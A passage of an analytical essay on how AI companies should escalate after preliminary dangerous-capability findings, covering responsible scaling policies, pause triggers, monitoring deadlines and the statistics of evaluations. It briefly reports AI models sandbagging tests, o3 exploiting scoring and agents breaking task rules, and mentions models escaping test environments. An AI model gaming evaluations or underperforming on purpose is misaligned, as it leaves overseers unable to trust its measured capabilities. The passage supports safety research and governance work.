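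Karnofsky doubts that competitors would ever voluntarily reciprocate a pause. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating. If he is right, only governments can solve the problem. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation than it has.

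The collective-action argument gives a company no particular reason to wait for confirmation, because pausing alone would help less careful rivals just as much if the company were certain its model was dangerous. The argument also doesn't apply to milder forms of escalation. A company can monitor a model more closely, or tell a government about it, without giving up its lead.

### What Anthropic put in place of the trigger

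Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, it promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard unconditionally.

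Under version 3.4, in force since July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly available models and some internal ones. Anthropic has to describe the models' capabilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a major reason for proceeding is that competitors are creating similar risks anyway, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

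Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows that this is far from a simple trigger. Its section on misaligned models (those that might pursue harmful goals of their own) rests on eight claims, many expressed as likelihoods. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", but lists among the limitations that it may have underestimated those capabilities.

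Anthropic must also publish an analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those models. In the second case, it has 30 days from the determination to publish. The 30-day rule covers only the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the risk of automated research, so it does not apply to an internal model that has become more dangerous only in biology.

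A preliminary finding doesn't start the 30-day period for publishing an analysis. Suppose an internal model produces a worrying test result on day 0, and Anthropic investigates for 45 days before determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. It then has until day 75 to publish its analysis. The policy sets no deadline for the investigation, whereas under version 2.2 the company aimed to finish its assessment in about a month. However, Anthropic doesn't need proof to make this determination, only to conclude that the model "could pose" such risks.

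Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It would then hold back until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The promise therefore binds Anthropic only when there is strong evidence about its competitors as well as its own model. Karnofsky admits that competitors' capabilities and safeguards are very hard to know.

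Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap to replace the pressure that the old trigger created. It sets dated goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, but the company reports publicly on its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one early success. In February, the company gave itself until January 2027 to develop an internal method that could match its outside bug hunters at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, and it declared the goal complete on October 6. This shows that the roadmap can motivate work, but because the company set the target and judged the result itself, it does not show whether an outsider would have agreed that the goal was met.

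### Trusting a company to act later

The harshest criticism of version 3.0 concerns broken promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protection. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on this commitment when they decided whether to support or join the company. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as recalling more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him the policy was binding. Karnofsky replies that the company always had the right to revise the policy, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone.

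Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old rule regardless. Habryka calls it unworkable and thinks the company was right to drop it, but wants Anthropic held accountable for promising it. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Williams and Freund also were rather negative at first but became more positive, because they prefer openness about constraints to a commitment the company would not keep. They value the new reports, especially those on internal models, but worry that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more transparent.

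The loss of trust especially weakens the case for waiting, because a company that asks for time to collect better evidence is also asking others to believe that it will act once it has that evidence. In a second post on the new policy, Mowshowitz objects that nothing in it automatically blocks a release, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its safety argument is strong enough. Chris Painter of METR supports the new transparency but fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

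Anthropic can still choose to stop, and in late 2026 it did so to a limited extent. On November 30, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was delaying training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and it is debatable whether six weeks meets that condition.

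## The case for matching each step to the strength of the evidence

A company can escalate in stages. Telling a safety lead about a strange test score takes a few minutes, so the first signal justifies it. Halting a training run is far more disruptive and, on the middle view, should require better evidence. Someone who holds this view can accept both that proof may come too late and that a weak finding shouldn't trigger drastic measures, because the two arguments mostly concern different steps.

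The middle view also eases the pressure that automatic triggers put on testers to play down results. Testers have much less reason to do that if a result leads only to a memo and two more weeks of tests.

### Starting with cheap tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template policy for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. A developer using it runs low-cost benchmarks and sets a pre-hazard threshold for each, a score well below what human experts and leading models achieve. METR leaves the thresholds blank but gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. A developer might therefore set the threshold at 45% (an invented figure).

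A model that scores 45% is probably far from being able to help anyone build a weapon, and the company doesn't treat it as if it could. A designated team tells the chief executive, an outside auditor and the rest of the staff that stricter rules now apply, starting with much more thorough testing. The main difference from Google DeepMind's alert thresholds is that a pre-hazard threshold leads first to better tests, while DeepMind's lead to a plan for stronger safeguards.

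Fixed scores like these are of little use to a leading developer. Anthropic's models already pass most quick biology tests, so every new model would trigger an alert. The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative called leading indicators, which are measurements that need few resources. Developers take them during training and compare them with results from earlier models. Suppose the score on a hard hacking test rose by about 5 points with each of the last three models, and the next model gains 20 (invented figures). The unusually large gain is a reason to investigate, whatever the score itself. An unexpectedly low score may also be a reason, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

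Developers can't yet reliably predict what a benchmark gain means for real-world capability, so the Forum usually responds to a jump in scores with more testing. If those tests confirm a worrying capability, the developer may tighten security for the rest of training, change who has access or add technical protections before staff use the model.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies similar reasoning to a hypothetical US government programme to build AI that matches humans in every cognitive field. Technical staff would have to report a capability when it reached a level well below the one dangerous enough to require a pause.

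### What each step should require

The table lists the steps roughly from least to most burdensome. Entries that name a source come from it, and entries in italics are illustrations.

| Step | Evidence it should need | Who decides | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal notice | METR: a cheap test reaches a pre-hazard threshold | METR: a designated role or team | *Very easily, with a second message* |
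| Extra tests | Frontier Model Forum: a leading indicator jumps in a dangerous field | *Head of testing* | *Nothing to undo, but the staff time is gone* |
| Tighter weight security | Frontier Model Forum: further tests confirm a worrying capability | Anthropic, version 2.2: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | *Easily, once engineers restore normal access* |
| Restricted access | Frontier Model Forum: a significant jump in capability | *Safety lead for two weeks, then the chief executive* | *Easily inside the company, less so once customers depend on the model* |
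| Outside testing | OpenAI: the company cannot rule out the capability | *Safety lead* | *Only partly, since outsiders keep what they learn* |
| Paused training | METR: four weeks into full testing, the company cannot confirm that security matches the model's capabilities | Hastings-Woodhouse: any technical employee at first, then the board | *Training can restart, but the lost time is gone* |
| Withheld release | METR: the company has not yet confirmed that security matches capabilities | Frontier Model Forum: a designated decision-maker who can approve or block release | *At any time, though customers may have gone elsewhere* |

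Together, these sources don't give a clear scale for matching each step to the evidence. The Forum would let a developer restrict access after a capability jump, but mentions tighter security only for cases where further tests have confirmed the concern. If a model might help with pathogens, the developer should probably tighten security at least as early as it restricts access, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

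Under METR's condition, a company has to pause if, after four weeks, it still can't show that the model is adequately protected, even if there is no strong evidence that the model is dangerous. This addresses a problem with the simplest form of the middle view. If disruptive steps required strong evidence of danger, which may never arrive, a company could keep to less disruptive ones indefinitely.

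A company also should not always begin at the top of the table. The Forum points out that a deployment the developer can quickly modify is a good way to learn about risks that grow gradually, but not about sudden, severe harm. If a model might break out of its test environment, the company should isolate it at once and send the memo afterwards.

### Interim measures

Section 6.2 of Anthropic's version 2.2 policy covered models that needed ASL-3 safeguards before the company could put those safeguards in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, which had to be faster or simpler to set up but provide the same level of assurance as the full standard. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

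For a model already in use, Anthropic could block some responses, make its automated monitoring more sensitive or switch users to a less capable model in one field. To protect the weights, it could store them on a dedicated, isolated network. Such measures are quick partly because they are crude. A company can block nearly every question about viruses in an afternoon, but building a filter that stops attackers without obstructing vaccine researchers takes much longer. Anthropic therefore promised to choose the measures that met its safety criteria and changed the customer's experience least.

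Such restrictions can apply to a single ability. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, it planned to limit the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

If interim measures proved inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem was security. Anthropic expected to need such restrictions rarely. Of the protective steps here, only deletion would require a company to train the model again to reverse it.

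Anthropic's policy also allowed a step between normal training and a pause. If tests showed that a model was barely below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training until the ASL-3 measures were ready. For example, the officer might allow effective compute to double, instead of the usual fourfold increase, before the next round of full tests.

Anthropic's policy called for interim measures only after full testing. Under the middle view, the company would take the gentler ones sooner. The Forum reports that some developers go further and deploy safeguards meant to be sufficient whatever the tests show, then finish testing while a limited group uses the model. That works well when the safeguards already exist, because the company doesn't have to determine how capable the model is before protecting it.

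### Letting a deadline decide

Under a time-limited default, a company decides in advance what will happen if nobody settles a question by a certain time. OpenAI's rule for top-priority monitoring alerts is an example, although it covers what a model is doing rather than findings about what it could do. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detection.

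OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot then clear a top-priority alert within another 30 minutes, so up to an hour may pass between detection and the pause. The alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, and a disagreement among them leads to a pause instead of a longer meeting.

A company couldn't use the same deadline for a capability finding. Staff can read a record of what the model has just done, but finding out what it could do may take experts a couple of weeks or more. OpenAI's rule also pauses only one activity, which is usually much less disruptive than stopping a training run. METR's four-week limit fits capability findings better. If testing starts on day 3 and the company still can't confirm on day 31 that its security is good enough, it has to halt frontier development.

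Time limits can also make a drastic step cheap enough to take on weak evidence. If a pause costs $2 million a day (an invented figure), an hour costs about $83,000 and six weeks cost $84 million, so it would make little sense to require the same evidence for both. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run, but might have to justify the decision to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours.

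Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker who suspects a defect can pull a cord to stop production. Under the plan, an employee could abuse the power to pause work in order to sabotage the project, but longer pauses require more senior approval, which limits the damage. Each pause would probably hurt a private company with close competitors more, but an hour's delay would rarely change its position.

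### When the cheap steps are the only ones taken

A company that has sent a memo, ordered more tests and added monitoring can point to those steps, and may then feel less pressure to do anything that would delay a product. More testing is an especially convenient substitute for such action because there is always another question to investigate. Interim measures carry a similar risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed them to continue until the full safeguards were ready, but set no deadline for those safeguards.

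A preset deadline is the best reply, provided the company can't choose when the countdown starts. METR counts its four weeks from the beginning of full testing, but its template sets no limit on how long a company can wait to begin testing after a model reaches a pre-hazard threshold. If a model reached the threshold on day 0 and the company began full testing on day 20, it wouldn't have to halt until day 48. Counting from the first result would close this gap.

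METR also asks companies to publish two kinds of score, which would make stalling easier to spot. The first, an "early warning threshold", is the score below which the company is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The second, a "hazardous capability indicator", is the company's best estimate of how a model with that capability would score. If the two were 40% and 70%, for example, outsiders would expect the company to be investigating a model that scored 55%, and could ask what it was doing about one that scored 75%.

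### Discretion under commercial pressure

At each of the seven steps, a company can decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough. The Forum often uses the word "may" when describing protective measures in its account of current practice, and even METR's template only has companies "consider" security requirements for models with advanced hacking abilities. After OpenAI slowed its training in August, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

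It helps to set the conditions for each step in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions may become more ad hoc. Companies can also name the people who decide. The Forum describes decision-makers with the authority to stop a release or a training run, who formally accept responsibility for the remaining risk. This prevents several teams from sharing responsibility with nobody accountable for the result.

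But naming an executive doesn't remove the commercial pressure. The Forum expects the same person to balance safety against the company's other priorities. METR's template has a stronger check, because an outside organisation must approve the company's safety case before it trains its leading model further. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the board for decisions that may be irreversible, and a simple majority for less risky, reversible ones. Either arrangement would slow a company down, so it suits the steps at the bottom of the table better than those at the top. A safety lead who needed a board vote to restrict access for two weeks would lose most of the benefit of acting early.

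### Getting back to normal

Provisional restrictions can also last much longer than anyone intended. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and its current policy makes them a minimum standard. That is easy to defend because the models have grown more capable, but it would be much harder to justify a training pause that continued only because nobody had written down how it should end.

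The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing AI development should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. OpenAI partly followed this approach in August, when it let paused Astra work resume once that work met the new security requirements, starting with safety and alignment work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened and tested its research environments. OpenAI was to hold its largest planned run until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment, which is a much vaguer condition than a list of security controls.

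Anthropic delayed training by six weeks to improve security and alignment, so the delay had both a purpose and an end date. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that training would move from November to January. Outsiders can easily check a date, but it may arrive before the work is finished. A safety standard is harder to check, and the company may be tempted to lower it. Using both a date and a standard gives some protection against each problem.

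The condition must also be one that the company can meet. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow training to resume only after technical staff had presented a convincing safety case to the board, but concedes that watertight cases for very advanced models may not be possible before those models are trained. Such a pause could last for years. That may be right if the danger is great enough, but the people who impose the pause should know that it could last that long.

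A company that restricts access because of a preliminary finding could state at the outset what would end the restriction. For example, it could end once outside testers rule out the capability or the new safeguards withstand expert attack. If neither happened within 60 days, the board would have to vote, and the restriction would stay in force until a majority agreed to lift it.

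## How far a first test result can be trusted

A company can match its response to the evidence only if it can tell how strong the evidence is. Suppose testers give a new model 20 hacking tasks, with an alert threshold of 50%, and the model solves 12. Its score of 60% is above the threshold. But those 20 tasks are a small sample of the ones the testers could have chosen, and a different 20 might have produced a score of 45% or 75%.

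*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a score only estimates how the model would do on the whole pool. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For 12 out of 20, that is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 21 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 39% to 81%, so it may well be below the alert threshold.

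Testers need four times as many tasks to halve that margin. It is about 11 points with 80 tasks and 5 points with about 370. Comparisons between models are noisier because both scores contain errors. On a 20-task test, the margin on the difference is about 30 points, so a new model could score 20 points higher than its predecessor by luck. Testers can narrow this margin without adding tasks by comparing the two models task by task, which cuts the variance by a third in one of Miller's examples. Even so, Miller calculates that a test needs roughly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

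Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that benchmarks of advanced skills often have only tens or hundreds of items, because high-quality questions are expensive to produce.

### When the model solves nothing

If the model fails all 20 tasks, the testers still can't confidently rule out a true success rate of about 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). An attacker who tried 20 similar targets with such a model could expect nearly three successes. Miller's formula gives a standard error of zero for 20 failures out of 20, which wrongly implies that the model can never succeed.

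Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known true success rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better on small samples. The choice makes little difference for 12 successes in 20, where the Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%. It matters much more for scores near zero, which a company would use to clear a model.

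This makes the cannot-rule-out rule very demanding for short tests. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 1%, the model would have to fail about 300 independent tasks in a row. Testers would also have to be sure that poor prompting or deliberate underperformance did not explain the failures.

### Running the same test again

A model can score differently on the same tasks from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) with AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. They ran combinations of three models and two sets of supporting software ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even when they turned off the deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words. Two runs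 often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then pursued a different solution.

Much of this variation averages out over 500 tasks, but it doesn't when a finding depends on only one or two. On one office task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range model took a coding test five times. Its overall score barely changed, but 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others.

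For dangerous capabilities, the average success rate may not be the most relevant figure. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying until a break-in works, and the 34.4% for one who gets only one chance, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the target. Before it sees the results, a company should decide which of these figures its alert threshold refers to.

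Rerunning a test is quick, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chances of success on the tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from the model's inconsistency and one-third from the choice of tasks. On a 20-task test, the margin of error would be about 22 points for a single run and about 15 for five runs, and more runs could not reduce it below about 13.

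Small differences can take many runs to establish. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. When they compared pairings using three runs, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A company whose model is close to its alert threshold may face the same difficulty, though one whose model is far above it will not.

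### Wrong grades and leaked answers

Repeating a test doesn't correct an error that recurs in every run. If a model can't solve any of 20 tasks, but the scoring software wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that the software will credit the model with at least one success. That error rate is too high if a single success is enough to set off an alarm.

Models can also find ways to score well without doing the task properly. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of the 312 repeated runs broke the rules on how agents could use the data, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Without those 10, the best result fell from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When METR tested OpenAI's o3, the model exploited the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, o3 would have scored well above the human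 experts if METR had counted those attempts.

This kind of cheating is especially likely to mislead a company that looks for unusually high scores, because the invalid results are among the highest. Testers can usually catch it by reading the record of what the model did. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how researchers revised *CORE-Bench*, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. They combined automated and manual checks of agents' logs to find threats to the test's validity, then released a corrected version with 39 tasks.

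Leaked test questions are harder to detect. If the questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized them. Suppose 6 of the 20 hacking tasks had leaked and the model solved all 6 from memory, plus 6 of the remaining 14. Its score would still be 60%, but its success rate on unfamiliar tasks would be only 43%, below the alert threshold. Rerunning the test would reproduce the inflated score.

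The risk is real for biology tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants came across questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of them early. The other was LAB-Bench, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among the benchmarks developers commonly use to compare models' biological skills. The best remedy is a set of new, private questions, but experts need time to write them, so it helps to have some ready before a worrying result comes in.

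### Ten checkpoints, ten chances of a false alarm

A company that tests often will get some alarming results by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of flagging a safe model, and the company tests ten safe checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the errors are independent. Checkpoints from the same training run often face the same tasks and the same faulty grader, so the true figure is probably lower, but false alarms are more likely to come in groups.

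The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. If the company lowers the false-positive rate to 0.5% per test, the chance of a false alarm over ten tests is back to about 5%. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes two of the more refined methods statisticians have developed for checking results repeatedly as data accumulate. The Pocock method applies the same strict standard at every check, while the O'Brien-Fleming method is strictest at the first checks and relaxes later.

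Neither method suits this problem very well. The O'Brien-Fleming method is most likely to miss a dangerous model at the start, when a warning would give the most lead time. Both methods also limit false positives without accounting for how much worse a miss might be. If an alarm leads only to another test, the company can keep a loose standard for the first result and apply a stricter one to the two results together.

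### What a second test adds

How much a positive result should raise concern depends partly on how likely the danger was before the test. Suppose 10% of models like the one being tested are above the capability threshold, and the test flags 90% of those but also 20% of the models below it. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models.

| Results so far | Over the threshold | Below the threshold | Chance that a model with these results is over |
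|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One positive | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Two positives | 81 | 36 | 69% |
| Three positives | 73 | 7 | 91% |
| One positive, then one negative | 9 | 144 | 6% |

After one positive result, the model is still probably safe, because safe models are so much more common than dangerous ones that false positives outnumber true positives. A second positive from an independent test raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 33% to 69%.

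The difference can greatly affect what the company should do. In the earlier invented example, a month without extra protection had an expected loss of $20 million when the chance of danger was 10%. That loss rises to about $67 million at 33% and about $138 million at 69%. If a month's pause costs $60 million and gives the same protection, it is not worth the money before any test, roughly breaks even after one positive result, and is clearly worthwhile after two. Extra monitoring that costs $1 million is worth adding at every stage, including after one positive and one negative result.

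These probabilities depend heavily on the starting assumption. One positive result raises the chance that a model is over the threshold to about 4% if only 1% of comparable models are over it, and to 82% if half are. The two error rates are also uncertain, because measuring them properly requires a good number of models already known to be over or under the threshold, and a company that needs the test has no other reliable way to identify them.

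The second test also has to be independent, which is hard to arrange. If it reuses the first test's tasks or scaffolding, it is likely to repeat the first test's mistakes. Suppose a safe model that wrongly triggered the first test has a 60% chance of triggering the second, and a dangerous model has a 95% chance. Two positives then raise the probability that the model is dangerous to only 44%, instead of the 69% expected if the tests were independent. If the second test repeated every mistake of the first, the probability would stay at 33%, the same as after one positive.

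The same problem arises within a single test if several of its tasks come from the same source. Statisticians measure it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per source and ρ is how similar results from the same source are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 20 hacking tasks came from four simulated networks, with five tasks each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 3. The 20 tasks would give only about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the margin around the 60% score would grow from 21 points to 37.

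*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with a small language model and a set of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points. With ten variants each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much weaker for programming tasks from the same software project, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A company can use earlier models' results to estimate how much its own tasks overlap before it relies on those tasks to test a new model.

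A good second test would use new tasks, different scaffolding and preferably different people. Expert red-teaming does this better than a longer version of the original benchmark.

### From test scores to real harm

Even a perfectly accurate score doesn't establish whether the model would help someone cause harm. The gap between test performance and real-world harm can be fairly small for hacking, because testers can watch a model attack a realistic system. It is much wider for biological weapons, because a person has to carry out the work. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), leading models score around 52% on a difficult test of practical virology, compared with about 22% for human experts. If such scores translated directly into help for novices, these models would already be helping them a lot.

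Zhang and colleagues gave 57 biology novices difficult computer-based problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices didn't get as much out of them as they could have.

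The laboratory results were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

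This doesn't show that the models were no help. People with AI got further in most procedures, and across all tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have made people somewhat less successful or more than doubled their success. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core steps. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

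Expert judgement predicted the trial's results no better than the benchmarks did. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core steps. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

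These experiments measured different things, so their disagreement doesn't show that the benchmarks exaggerated the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer-based studies and laboratory work. Other trials don't resolve the disagreement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory studies with only 8 and 10 participants, and results that range from no evidence of uplift to a 2.53-fold increase with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it offers little reassurance about much more capable ones.

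The developer Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a virus, with help from either a pre-launch version of its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the study's results were not statistically significant and it included no laboratory work, so the company treated it as one piece of evidence among several. That caution was reasonable, but it doesn't settle how many such pieces are enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would show that a model has crossed a biological threshold. Developers also haven't agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant".

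### What a few more days can settle

Testers can resolve some of these doubts without using up much lead time. Within hours, they can read the logs of a model's most alarming successes and often find out whether the model cheated or the grader made a mistake. In a few days, they can rerun the automated tests and add any tasks they have in reserve. A second opinion from red-teamers may take a couple of weeks. It makes sense to get these results before taking an expensive step such as a long pause, provided the company has interim safeguards in place.

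Anthropic has found that an uplift trial is too slow to settle a preliminary finding. Hong and colleagues began laboratory work in late June 2025 and published nearly eight months later, in February 2026. Such trials are more useful for setting alert thresholds in advance.

A company also can't learn from more testing of the same model how much uplift society should tolerate, or what proportion of similar models are dangerous. If those are the only doubts left, the company will be just as uncertain after another month of benchmarks. When a first result arrives, the company could write down which doubts the next tests should resolve, what results would change its decision and when it expects to have them. If it can't name a result that would change its decision, it should decide on the evidence it already has.

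## How much tests understate what a model can do

Random error can raise or lower a score, but weak prompting, missing tools and refusals nearly always lower it. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one. A model that breaks into a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but when a model fails, someone more skilled than the tester may still succeed with it.

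Suppose 30% of models like the one being tested are over the capability threshold, and the test wrongly flags 10% of those below it (all figures here are invented). Skilled testers would catch 90% of the models over the threshold, but hurried testers would catch only 50%. After a positive result, the chance that the model is over the threshold is 79% with skilled testers and 68% with hurried ones. After a negative result, the chance is about 5% with skilled testers and 19% with hurried ones. Poor elicitation therefore makes a positive result only slightly less reliable, but it makes a negative result about four times as likely to be wrong.

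### What improvements after training are worth

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured the gains from better prompts, new tools and other improvements to a finished model in a common unit. For each improvement, they estimated how much more training computation a developer would have needed to reach the same score without it. If the developer would have needed five times as much, the "compute-equivalent gain" is 5.

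One of the review's examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The table gives one example of each type of improvement in the review.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training computation | Running cost, compared with before |
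|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting: asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding: an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers: a second model picks the best of 100 | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
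| Better data: training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Many attackers could afford these costs. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000, not counting labour. A 200-fold increase in running costs would be a serious problem for a company with millions of users, but much less of one for someone who needs a single answer.

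The estimates are rough, because the researchers relied on results from other papers and could often calculate only a lower bound. The gains also vary widely between tasks. OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, more than a year after GPT-3 became available. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language benchmarks. A large gain on one test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has become better at planning a cyberattack.

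The figures are also three years old. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so testers now capture some of these gains from the start. Extra attempts can still make a large difference, as Bjarnason and colleagues found with programming tasks.

Testers can also miss well-known techniques. Anthropic's testers, for example, left step-by-step prompting out of some rushed evaluations. By Davidson and colleagues' estimate, this omission alone could change a result by more than a fourfold increase in effective compute would, and an increase of that size was enough to trigger full testing under Anthropic's old policy.

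### Whose skill the testers should match

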